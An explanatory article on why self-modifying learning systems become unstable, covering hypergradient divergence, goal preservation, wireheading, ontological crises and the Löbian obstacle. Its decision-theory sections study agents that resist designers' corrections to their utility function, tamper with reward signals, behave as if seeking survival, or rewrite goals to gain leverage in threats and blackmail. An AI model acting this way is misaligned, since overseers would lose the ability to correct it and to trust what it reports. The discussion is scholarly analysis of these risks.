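# Why self-modifying learning systems become unstable when they learn new ways to learn, and what has been tried to prevent it

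## What it means for a learning system to change how it learns

A learning system is a program that changes its own behaviour in response to data. People usually write the procedure for making those changes in advance, and it stays the same while the system learns. A spam filter, for example, adjusts the weight of each word after every labelled message, but always uses the same formula. A self-modifying learning system can change the procedure too. It might alter the size of its corrections, the form in which it stores what it knows, the goal it pursues, or the test for whether a change goes ahead. A better procedure improves everything the system learns afterwards, but a mistake in the procedure spoils whatever the system learns with it, possibly including the next revision of the procedure.

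The idea of self-improving AI is older than the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence, according to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007). The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines. Good described no mechanism, but Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for one in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He proposed that a system treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and then also improve how it improves those strategies. Schmidhuber drew partly on EURISKO, an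 earlier program that modified its own rules of thumb, and conceded that his results contained no concrete case of self-reference. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) credits the phrase to a book chapter that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, but it already appears in a 2002 version of that chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky had used similar terms before then, announcing a design for "self-enhancing intelligences" in 1998 and writing of "recursive self-enhancement" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By 2026 the AI company Anthropic was using "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

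### Three levels

The lowest level is the system's current settings or behavior, such as the word weights in the spam filter or the moves a game-playing program would make. The next level is the update rule, the procedure that changes the lowest level in response to data. The most common update rule is gradient descent. It computes the slope of the error with respect to each adjustable number, called the gradient, and subtracts that slope times a step size from the number. The top level is the meta-level, which changes the update rule or approves changes to it. In ordinary machine learning, the meta-level is mostly a person who sees that training is going badly and picks a smaller step size.

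Whether the system can edit its own meta-level matters a great deal. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) described evolution shaping humans as "B" optimizing "A", and a program working on itself as "C" optimizing "C". The later chapter calls the first kind of process weakly self-improving. An outside improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing store of material, as human brains have worked on human culture. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the material also improve the improver. Yudkowsky used the distinction to argue about speed, warning that the growth of culture is no guide to how fast a strongly self-improving program would advance. The distinction matters at least as much for reliability, because an engineer can keep relying on tests of a fixed improver, but an improver that edits itself may no longer be the system that was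 tested.

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own update rule, goals, code, memory or approval procedure. The change need not be an improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their code to evade detection but leave the underlying algorithm unchanged. Gains from repeated self-modification can also run out. Yampolskiy describes an optimizing compiler applied to its own source code, which might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that also improves its ability to improve itself.

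### The parts a system might edit

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the most systematic inventory of what a learner can change about itself, dividing it into five editable parts. These are the update rule, including its schedules and stopping conditions; the representation, which determines what kinds of pattern the learner can express; the architecture, which governs how information flows between components; the substrate, which is the underlying machine and memory; and the scheduler or filter that chooses and approves edits.

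Their small example shows why it helps to distinguish these kinds of change. A learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may switch to another update rule from a short list, and it may also raise the degree of the polynomial. Switching the rule changes how the learner searches among the predictors it already has. Raising the degree gives it new predictors, which is more dangerous to allow.

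The five do not include goals. In the framework of Wang and colleagues, a separate utility function ranks the proposed edits and stays fixed while the rest of the learner changes. Real systems don't guarantee that this function stays fixed, so goals belong on the list too. The approval procedure needs particular care because, when it works, it can catch a bad edit to any other part, and a bad edit to the procedure itself lets later errors through everywhere. Workshop organisers at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) noted that agents built on language models already rewrite their own prompts and code.

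### Instability in a learner with one number

A learning system is unstable when small errors grow or cycle instead of shrinking, or when repeated changes erode abilities or goals it had. Errors can grow or cycle even in almost the simplest possible learner.

Suppose a learner consists of a single number, x, and its error is half of x squared, so the best value is x = 0. The gradient of this error is x itself, so each step of gradient descent subtracts the step size times x from x. Starting from 10 with a step size of 0.5, x halves at every step, going to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. Any constant step size between 0 and 2 brings x towards 0 from any starting point, because each step multiplies x by one minus the step size.

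Now let the learner adjust the step size as it goes. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, do this by applying gradient descent to the step size itself, a method that Almeida and colleagues had proposed in 1998. The derivative of the error after a step, taken with respect to the step size that produced it, is minus the product of the last two gradients. Moving against that derivative gives the rule:

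new step size = old step size + b × (current gradient × previous gradient)

If two successive gradients have the same sign, the last step stopped short of the minimum, so the next should be longer. If they have opposite signs, the last step overshot, so the next should be shorter. The constant b, which the learner cannot change, sets how strongly the step size responds. Of the three levels, x is the current belief, gradient descent with its present step size is the update rule, and the formula containing b is a fixed meta-level.

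The first step has no previous gradient, so the step size stays at 0.5 and x moves from 10 to 5. At the second step, the product of the gradients is 5 × 10 = 50, and the outcome depends on b.

With b = 0.01, the step size becomes 0.5 + 0.01 × 50 = 1, and x becomes 5 − 1 × 5 = 0. The learner has reached the minimum in two steps, whereas the fixed rule gets closer with each step but never reaches it.

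With b = 0.05, the step size becomes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, and x becomes 5 − 15 = −10. The latest two gradients are −10 and 5, and their product is −50, so the step size falls back to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x becomes −10 + 5 = −5. The next product is (−5) × (−10) = 50, so the step size returns to 3 and x becomes −5 + 15 = 10. The product is then −50 again, so the step size falls to 0.5 and x returns to 5. The learner repeats the cycle 10, 5, −10, −5 forever.

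With b = 0.06, the step size becomes 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and x becomes 5 − 17.5 = −12.5. The product is then −62.5, which lowers the step size by 3.75 to −0.25. Because the step size is negative, x moves uphill, to −15.625. The next product is about 195, which raises the step size to about 11.5 and moves x to about 164. Two steps later, x is below −5 billion.

| Step | x, step size fixed at 0.5 | b = 0.01: step size, x | b = 0.05: step size, x | b = 0.06: step size, x |
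|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5, 5 | 0.5, 5 | 0.5, 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1, 0 | 3, −10 | 3.5, −12.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1, 0 | 0.5, −5 | −0.25, −15.625 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1, 0 | 3, 10 | 11.47, 163.6 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 5 | −141.9, 23,372 |

In the cycling run, every correction to the step size has the right sign, but it responds to the previous step and is too large for the next. Baydin and colleagues derive their rule by assuming that the best step size changes little between consecutive steps. This assumption does no harm when b is small, but the margin is narrow. With b = 0.04, the learner overshoots to −7.5 and then lands exactly on 0.

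Letting the learner edit its step size also makes convergence depend on the starting point, whereas the fixed rule converges from any starting point. The product of gradients grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so b = 0.01, which was ideal from x = 10, fails from x = 25: the sequence runs 25, 12.5, −32.8, −48.4, 699. A successful test from one starting point therefore no longer shows that the learner will converge from another.

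Self-adjustment can still help in practice. Baydin and colleagues tried it on logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, and with small values of b it brought the performance of badly chosen step sizes closer to that of well-chosen ones. But the learner is still sensitive to b, a constant one level up. They point out that the learner could tune b by the same method, but that tuning would need its own fixed constant, and so on. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to avoid this regress with a neural network that modifies itself without any explicit optimization from above. Their policy of giving more computing time to the versions that perform better still stays fixed.

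Baydin and colleagues prove convergence for a variant of their method in which self-modification fades out, as the self-adjusted step size gradually gives way to a constant. The proof also assumes that the function is convex and has bounded gradients.

The later paper *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a version that divides the product by the squared gradient and keeps the step sizes within a bounded set. On a simple quadratic problem, the error can spike to 10^30 and then fall very fast. The paper attributes the spike to a warm-up period in which the method is still learning a good step size, not to true divergence. This explanation does not apply to the undivided rule above, which never recovers in the run with b = 0.06.

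Their remedy does carry over, at least in this case. A "null step" skips any move that would fail to reduce the error, while the step size goes on adjusting. With b = 0.06, the learner would stay at 5, rejecting moves to −12.5 and then 6.25, until the step size reached 1.625. It would then accept −3.125 and approach 0. This requires one extra evaluation of the error per step. It also assumes that the learner can measure its error exactly and cannot change what counts as error.

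### Three failures

In the example, the update process diverges, a term that here includes endless cycling. This failure is the easiest to notice because it shows up directly in the numbers.

A learner can also lose its ability to learn, or lose what it already knew, while all its numbers remain stable. In the crudest case, an edit that set both the step size and b to zero would stop x from ever moving again. The failure is harder to notice in the polynomial learner of Wang and colleagues, because each increase in degree may fit the available data better and so look like an improvement. If nothing caps the degree, the learner's capacity (the richness of its set of possible predictors) can grow without limit, and a good fit to past data then guarantees nothing about new data. New training may also overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

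A learning system's goal can change while its learning algorithm still works correctly. Suppose the one-number learner replaces its error function with half of (x − 3) squared. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 now halves the distance to 3 at every step, from any starting point. A null step would not prevent this, since the edited error falls each time. Under the original function, the learner settles at an error of 4.5 when it could have reached 0. Detecting this requires a copy of the original function.

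Preventing one of these failures may not prevent the others. A smaller b prevents the blow-up but does not protect the goal, and a cap on capacity does not affect which goal the learner pursues. A fixed meta-level could in principle guard against all three, but only where its checks apply. If the system may also rewrite the checks, it has to evaluate the new checks itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a system that reasons by proof can establish about its own proofs.

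Evidence about these failures comes from theory, experiments, and observation. Theoretical results show what must happen to any system that satisfies stated assumptions. Experiments test what happens under controlled conditions, including in learners whose update rule was itself learned through training. Observational evidence comes from the records of systems that people built and ran for their own purposes, where the conditions are realistic but the causes are harder to separate.

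## Decision-theoretic arguments about whether an agent would keep its goals

The one-number learner could start approaching 3 instead of 0 without resistance because it looked only one step ahead. An agent that plans might refuse such a change. The best-known argument that it would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is a drive to preserve the system's goal, which he set out in a 2008 conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

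An agent considering a new goal has not adopted it yet, so it compares the possible futures by the goal it already has. If a chess-playing agent switched to caring about draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so its current goal gives it a reason not to switch. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, which the original agent would consider one of the worst possible outcomes.

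The argument has three premises:

- The agent predicts the consequences of its actions, including its edits to itself.
- It evaluates those futures with its current utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is), not with the one it would have after the edit.
- It can tell what a proposed edit would do.

The last premise is hard to satisfy, because an edit meant to speed up an algorithm might subtly change a goal. For this reason, Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything.

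### Three ways to value an edit

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that the argument that an agent would keep its goals holds for only one of three plausible ways of calculating an action's value.

In this model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent can make any edit at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do, because if an agent with complete access to itself leaves its goal alone, less access should not make it more dangerous. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. Utility k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later steps count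 for less and the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Write u and π for the present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ for the ones that an action would install. The three ways to value the action are:

- hedonistic: expected value of u′ + γ × V(π)
- ignorant: expected value of u + γ × V(π)
- realistic: expected value of u + γ × V(π′)

V is the value of all later steps, which the agent calculates in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores future steps with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions whatever edits it makes. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the edited policy will choose its later actions.

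Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, that the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries and 10% when it doesn't, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The discounted weights of all the games add up to 10. If the agent keeps its goal, its expected discounted wins are 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it types the command, it still tries to win the current game but has no reason to try in later ones, so its expected discounted wins are 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5.

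| Agent | Value it calculates for keeping the goal | Value it calculates for switching | Choice | Discounted wins it actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches | 1.5 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 or 1.5 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps | 6 |

The theorems generalise the table. For a hedonistic agent, installing the utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation, because it achieves the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent does not distinguish between edits, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts does equally well by the original utility function, at least along the course of events that actually occurs.

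Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since these agents maximise the quantity that defines good performance. The result is stronger in that it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, and the ignorant agent also has such a policy.

If the designers of a realistic agent give it the wrong utility function and then try to correct the function, the agent counts the correction as a loss and resists. It may also remove a built-in habit of exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility. And if the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they valued, it has a reason to stop that learning.

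### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem covers only agents whose first policy is already optimal, and such agents have nothing to gain by improving themselves. Agents that could benefit from self-modification make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much those mistakes can reduce an agent's performance.

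Their main case is the ε-optimiser, an agent whose choices fall short of the best possible expected utility by at most a small amount ε. If the agent cannot edit itself, it brings this standard to every later decision. If it can, the standard binds only the version that makes the first choice, and that version may hand over to a worse one. The expected loss at step t can then be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

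This follows from discounting. At the start, the agent weights a loss at step t by γ^(t−1), so if it overlooks a loss of ε today, it will also overlook a much larger loss far enough in the future. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss it could overlook grows tenfold about every 22 steps. After 66 steps it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained from then on.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It replaces itself with a new version at every step. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions act perfectly and every later version takes the worst action. Valued from the first step, this plan is less than 0.01 worse than the best one. With heavier discounting the collapse can come sooner, after only eight steps when γ = 0.5.

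If the agent optimises perfectly, errors in its knowledge do not grow in this way. When its utility function is wrong by at most ε = 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for a discount factor γ of 0.9, however long it runs. The bound for mistaken beliefs about the environment is higher, about 1.65 for an error of the same nominal size, but it does not grow over time either. A discount factor that is too low also causes a bounded loss. The agent's later versions inherit its error without enlarging it, because the agent makes only edits that look optimal by the same slightly wrong standard.

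The exponential result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decay this way. Their model also leaves out human operators who could step in and correct the agent. How much the result matters depends partly on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care little about step 67, they have lost little. If they added discounting only to make planning tractable, the agent can ruin the period they care about while still meeting its specification. In both cases, the result shows that the theorem of Everitt and colleagues does not imply that an almost rational agent must almost preserve its goal.

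### Goals that refer to the wrong thing

An agent can also keep its goal and still be useless to the people who built it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which idealised agents would use a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

Consider an agent that maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1 and may have access to a box that delivers a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). With an average reward of 0.6, that threshold is about 71%.

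Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent whose goal refers only to its observations, and for an agent that tries to predict its observations, which it can make trivially predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment, because it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself. They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to survive, because it keeps receiving the false rewards as long as it stays intact. They support these claims with informal arguments more often than with full proofs.

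A reward maximiser that tampers with its reward signal does not change its goal, because its goal was always a high signal. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with evidence as a separate problem from self-modification. Under their theorem, the realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but it could still alter the chess program to report wins.

Defenders of the goal-preservation argument usually reply by narrowing its scope. Omohundro distinguishes a chess robot that wants a large number in its register of wins from one that wants to win games. Only the first has a reason to increment the register directly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise excludes reward-maximising learners and considers only future systems whose utility functions value states of affairs. Hibbard's reply to Ring and Orseau, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based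 Utility Functions*, proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment instead of from its raw observations. This requires an accurate model, though Hibbard adds that an agent with a bad model has more pressing problems, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one. Yampolskiy concluded in a 2013 survey that reward tampering remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity, despite the widespread opinion that such machines would choose not to tamper with their rewards.

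To keep a goal about the world, an agent must also be able to apply that goal after it changes how it models the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls a failure to do so an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model its surroundings. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and which may not include them at all, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. The agent cannot judge the change of model by its present goal in the way Omohundro describes, because the goal has no definite value in the futures that the new model predicts.

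De Blanc worked through a small case in which an agent wants to be at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method looks for translations between the old and new models, possibly probabilistic, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as accurately as possible. A search program minimised the mismatch, and the best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

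The same translation gives a less obvious answer for a goal in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell from the left. Under de Blanc's numbers, the fourth cell of the longer corridor gets the full utility of 1, while the third gets only about 0.5. In the original four-cell corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" are the same place, so the old goal didn't specify which of the two mattered. The method resolves this by comparing the structure of the two models, without any information about what the designers meant.

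De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal only in terms of its observations, which stay the same when its model changes, but this would expose it to the delusion box.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal preservation. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the agent's stored utility function is zero. The agent would best satisfy such a function by changing it. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it expects never to need. Third, an agent might add a preference for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Omohundro considered the first two unlikely in practice and credited the third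 to Carl Shulman.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, expect an agent to change its goal mainly when it expects the change to score better under its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change. Most of their examples extend the point about threats to promises, bargaining and blackmail. They mention utility functions that directly reward their own alteration only as a side case.

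In one example, an agent promises to reward a person called Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, rewarding her would no longer serve the agent's goal, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If the agent visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, she can believe it, and both may end up better off. In another example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent changes itself so that it would find any share below $80 unbearable, it will probably get $80, unless the other agent has made the same change, in which case neither gets anything.

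These cases satisfy all three of Omohundro's premises. The agent predicts the consequences, understands the edit and judges it by its present utility function, under which making the edit scores higher than not making it. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment's responses do not depend on the agent's edits to itself. This assumption fails when others can inspect the agent's code or infer its goals from its behaviour. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives another example, in which criminal systems accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration.

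A series of such changes can leave an agent with a goal it would originally have hated. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between an agent that values only paperclips and one that values only thumbtacks, in which both change their goals to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that values thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The allies agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The agent that originally valued only paperclips now wants to get rid of them, even though it approved both changes and each served the goal it had at the time.

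Miller and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which each new utility function includes a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse according to the previous one. If every version passes this on, no change can go ahead unless it is an improvement according to all the earlier goals. The drawback is that agents make these changes to win trust, and a partner will trust a changed goal less if the agent's earlier goals have made it easy to undo.

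The paper presents these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent must be intelligent enough to see the benefit of changing its goal, so in some environments its goal will depend on its intelligence. The argument does not affect the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. The published title, as Häggström (2020) reports it, reflects this limit by referring to the "strong" orthogonality thesis.

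### From ideal agents to trained networks

These arguments all assume an agent that plans with a utility function. Omohundro expected real systems to approach this ideal because the alternatives are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without becoming better off by their own standards. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect itself would look for such flaws and remove them before anyone exploited them.

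That is a prediction about what self-improving systems would become, and it gives no evidence about the networks that people train today. Any network can be described as maximising some utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the standard model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility to whatever the policy does. Such a description does not show that the network contains a goal, can foresee how an edit would affect that goal, or would act to protect it. In ordinary training, the network also does not choose its updates; gradient descent applies them whether or not they would serve any goal the network has. The theorems describe idealised agents and do not show that trained networks have stable goals.

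In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that language models might revise their priorities on reflection. They call a property reflectively stable if a system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. They worry about long tasks, in which an agent has to notice that a plan is failing and return to the purpose behind it. An agent that becomes good at reconsidering its plans might also reconsider its highest-level goals, and drop those that training instilled but that it would not endorse on inspection.

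Lucassen and colleagues tested the two parts of this scenario separately, mainly on two 2023 models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. To study reconsideration, they told the models to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, but chose equations that factoring would not solve. They interrupted at intervals to ask whether the model should change its method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it actually switched, which suggests that its behaviour followed its own judgement of the plan. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. In the other test, several models had to find by trial and error which of three options gave the highest reward. Performance did not clearly improve between GPT-4 versions.

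To study the stability of preferences, they asked the two models which card they would rather have in the card game Dominion, for every pair in a set of six cards. They looked for circular preferences like the one about the three cities. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked whether to keep or remove a cycle, GPT-4 chose removal every time under all six wordings of the question, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

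The abstract summarises this as preference instability increasing with scale and capability, but the measurements are mixed. GPT-4's stated preferences were more consistent to begin with, and Lucassen and colleagues do not know how to interpret this. The more capable model might have been approaching stable preferences that still allowed people to correct it, or it might have been moving towards resisting correction. It readily removed cycles from its preferences, which fits Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will make their preferences consistent. But a model that corrects an inconsistent ranking of cards keeps the goal of winning the game, so the test does not show that it would abandon a goal.

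## Why a reasoner cannot certify its own proof system

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent can tell what a proposed edit to itself would do. The strictest way to meet this condition is to refuse any edit without a mathematical proof that the result will serve the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents with this rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. They found that such an agent cannot use the obvious reasoning to approve a successor with the same rule and axioms, even an exact copy of itself, and they called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

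### A parent and its successor

Suppose a program controls the valves of a water tank and must keep the tank from ever overflowing. It reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it won't make the tank overflow. Doing nothing needs no proof, because the tank is safe when left alone.

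This program, the parent, now considers handing the valves to a faster successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. Handing over is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that it is safe. It might reason like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. So every action the successor takes will be safe.
3. So handing over the valves is safe.

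The parent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, and line 3 follows from line 2. The problem is the step from line 1, "T proves that the action is safe", to line 2, "the action is safe". To take that step, the parent has to prove in T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

The parent already relies on proofs in T for all its decisions, but it never needs this principle for its own actions. When it finds a proof that opening valve 3 is safe, it has "opening valve 3 is safe" as a theorem and can act on it without assuming that proofs in general are reliable. For the successor's actions, it has no particular proof to examine and knows only that some proof will exist.

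The parent could avoid the step by working out the successor's actions in advance and proving each one safe itself. But a parent that can do this has little use for a smarter successor. An agent can reason about smarter successors only in general terms, because foreseeing their every move would take a mind equal to theirs. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they think that formal models of self-improvement should respect it, and that the usual model of an agent that maximises expected utility does not. In the valve example, the parent respects the principle by proving something about all the successor's possible actions at once.

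### Löb's theorem

Write □X for "there is a proof of X in T", and A → B for "if A, then B". To get from line 1 to line 2, the parent needs T to prove □X → X, where X is the statement that some action is safe, and it needs this for every action the successor might take. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

If T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

So T can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The parent can certify the successor's proof that an action is safe only if T already proves that the action is safe.

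Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel had shown how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that statements about numbers can also describe proofs. With his method, for any X, one can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → X. L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X".

The proof also needs three facts about provability:

- **Checking.** If T proves A, then T also proves □A. A proof is a finite list of lines, and basic arithmetic is enough to check it mechanically.
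- **Combining.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one more line yields a proof of B.
- **Checking from within.** T proves □A → □□A. This is the checking fact again, now as a theorem of T instead of an observation about T.

Now assume that T proves □X → X. T then proves each of these lines in turn:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → X) | Half of the equivalence that defines L |
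| 2 | □(L → (□L → X)) | Checking, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → X) | Combining, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □X) | Combining, applied to the right-hand side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Checking from within |
| 6 | □L → □X | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → X | Line 6 and the assumption that □X → X |
| 8 | L | Line 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □L | Checking, applied to line 8 |
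| 10 | X | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any X. Line 7 uses the assumption to infer "X" from "X is provable", which is the same inference the parent wanted to make about its successor.

For example, X could be the false statement that opening every inlet at once is safe. If T proved □X → X, it would also prove X, and the parent's rule would allow it to flood the tank. A parent that could justify its trust for every possible action could therefore prove that every possible action is safe.

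Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement 0 = 1. Because T can refute 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

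### Trust that runs out

The parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Call the original theory T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating, for each kind of claim, that whatever T₀ proves is true. If T₀ proves only truths, so does T₁, and a parent that reasons in T₁ can take the step from line 1 to line 2 for a successor that reasons in T₀. But the parent still can't approve a successor that reasons in T₁, because the new axioms cover only what T₀ proves. Adding an axiom that everything the enlarged theory proves is true, including what it proves using that axiom, would make the theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

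Repeating the construction gives T₂, which can certify T₁, then T₃ and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 handovers, the current version reasons in T₀ and can't approve any further successor of this kind.

Starting at an infinite level can lengthen the chain of successors but can't make it endless. Mathematicians continue the counting numbers with infinite ordinals, the first of which, ω, comes after every finite number. The theory Tω contains the axioms of every finite-numbered theory, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor at any finite level, but not one at Tω. The first handover therefore drops to some finite number, and each later handover must drop further. An agent could start higher, at ω + 1 or far beyond, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

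The successors also lose mathematical strength. A type of sequence that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944 gives a concrete measure of this loss. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it. The base continues to increase by 1 at each step. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The terms keep rising for an extremely long time, but this sequence also ends at 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

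Goodstein proved that the sequence ends at 0 from every starting number. In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers, is consistent, it can't prove this general statement. It can prove the statement for each starting number separately, but it lacks the same step the parent lacked, from "there is a proof for every number" to "it is true for every number". If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ supplies that step and proves Goodstein's theorem.

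Suppose the valve controller could run a program that computes a Goodstein sequence from any number a user types in, and then closes the inlet. A parent with T₁ can prove that the inlet will eventually close whatever the user types. A successor with T₀ can prove this for any number it knows in advance, but not for all numbers, so it would have to reject a program its parent could safely have used. Even the sequence that starts from 4 is too long for any real controller to finish, so the example illustrates the loss of reasoning ability but has no engineering use.

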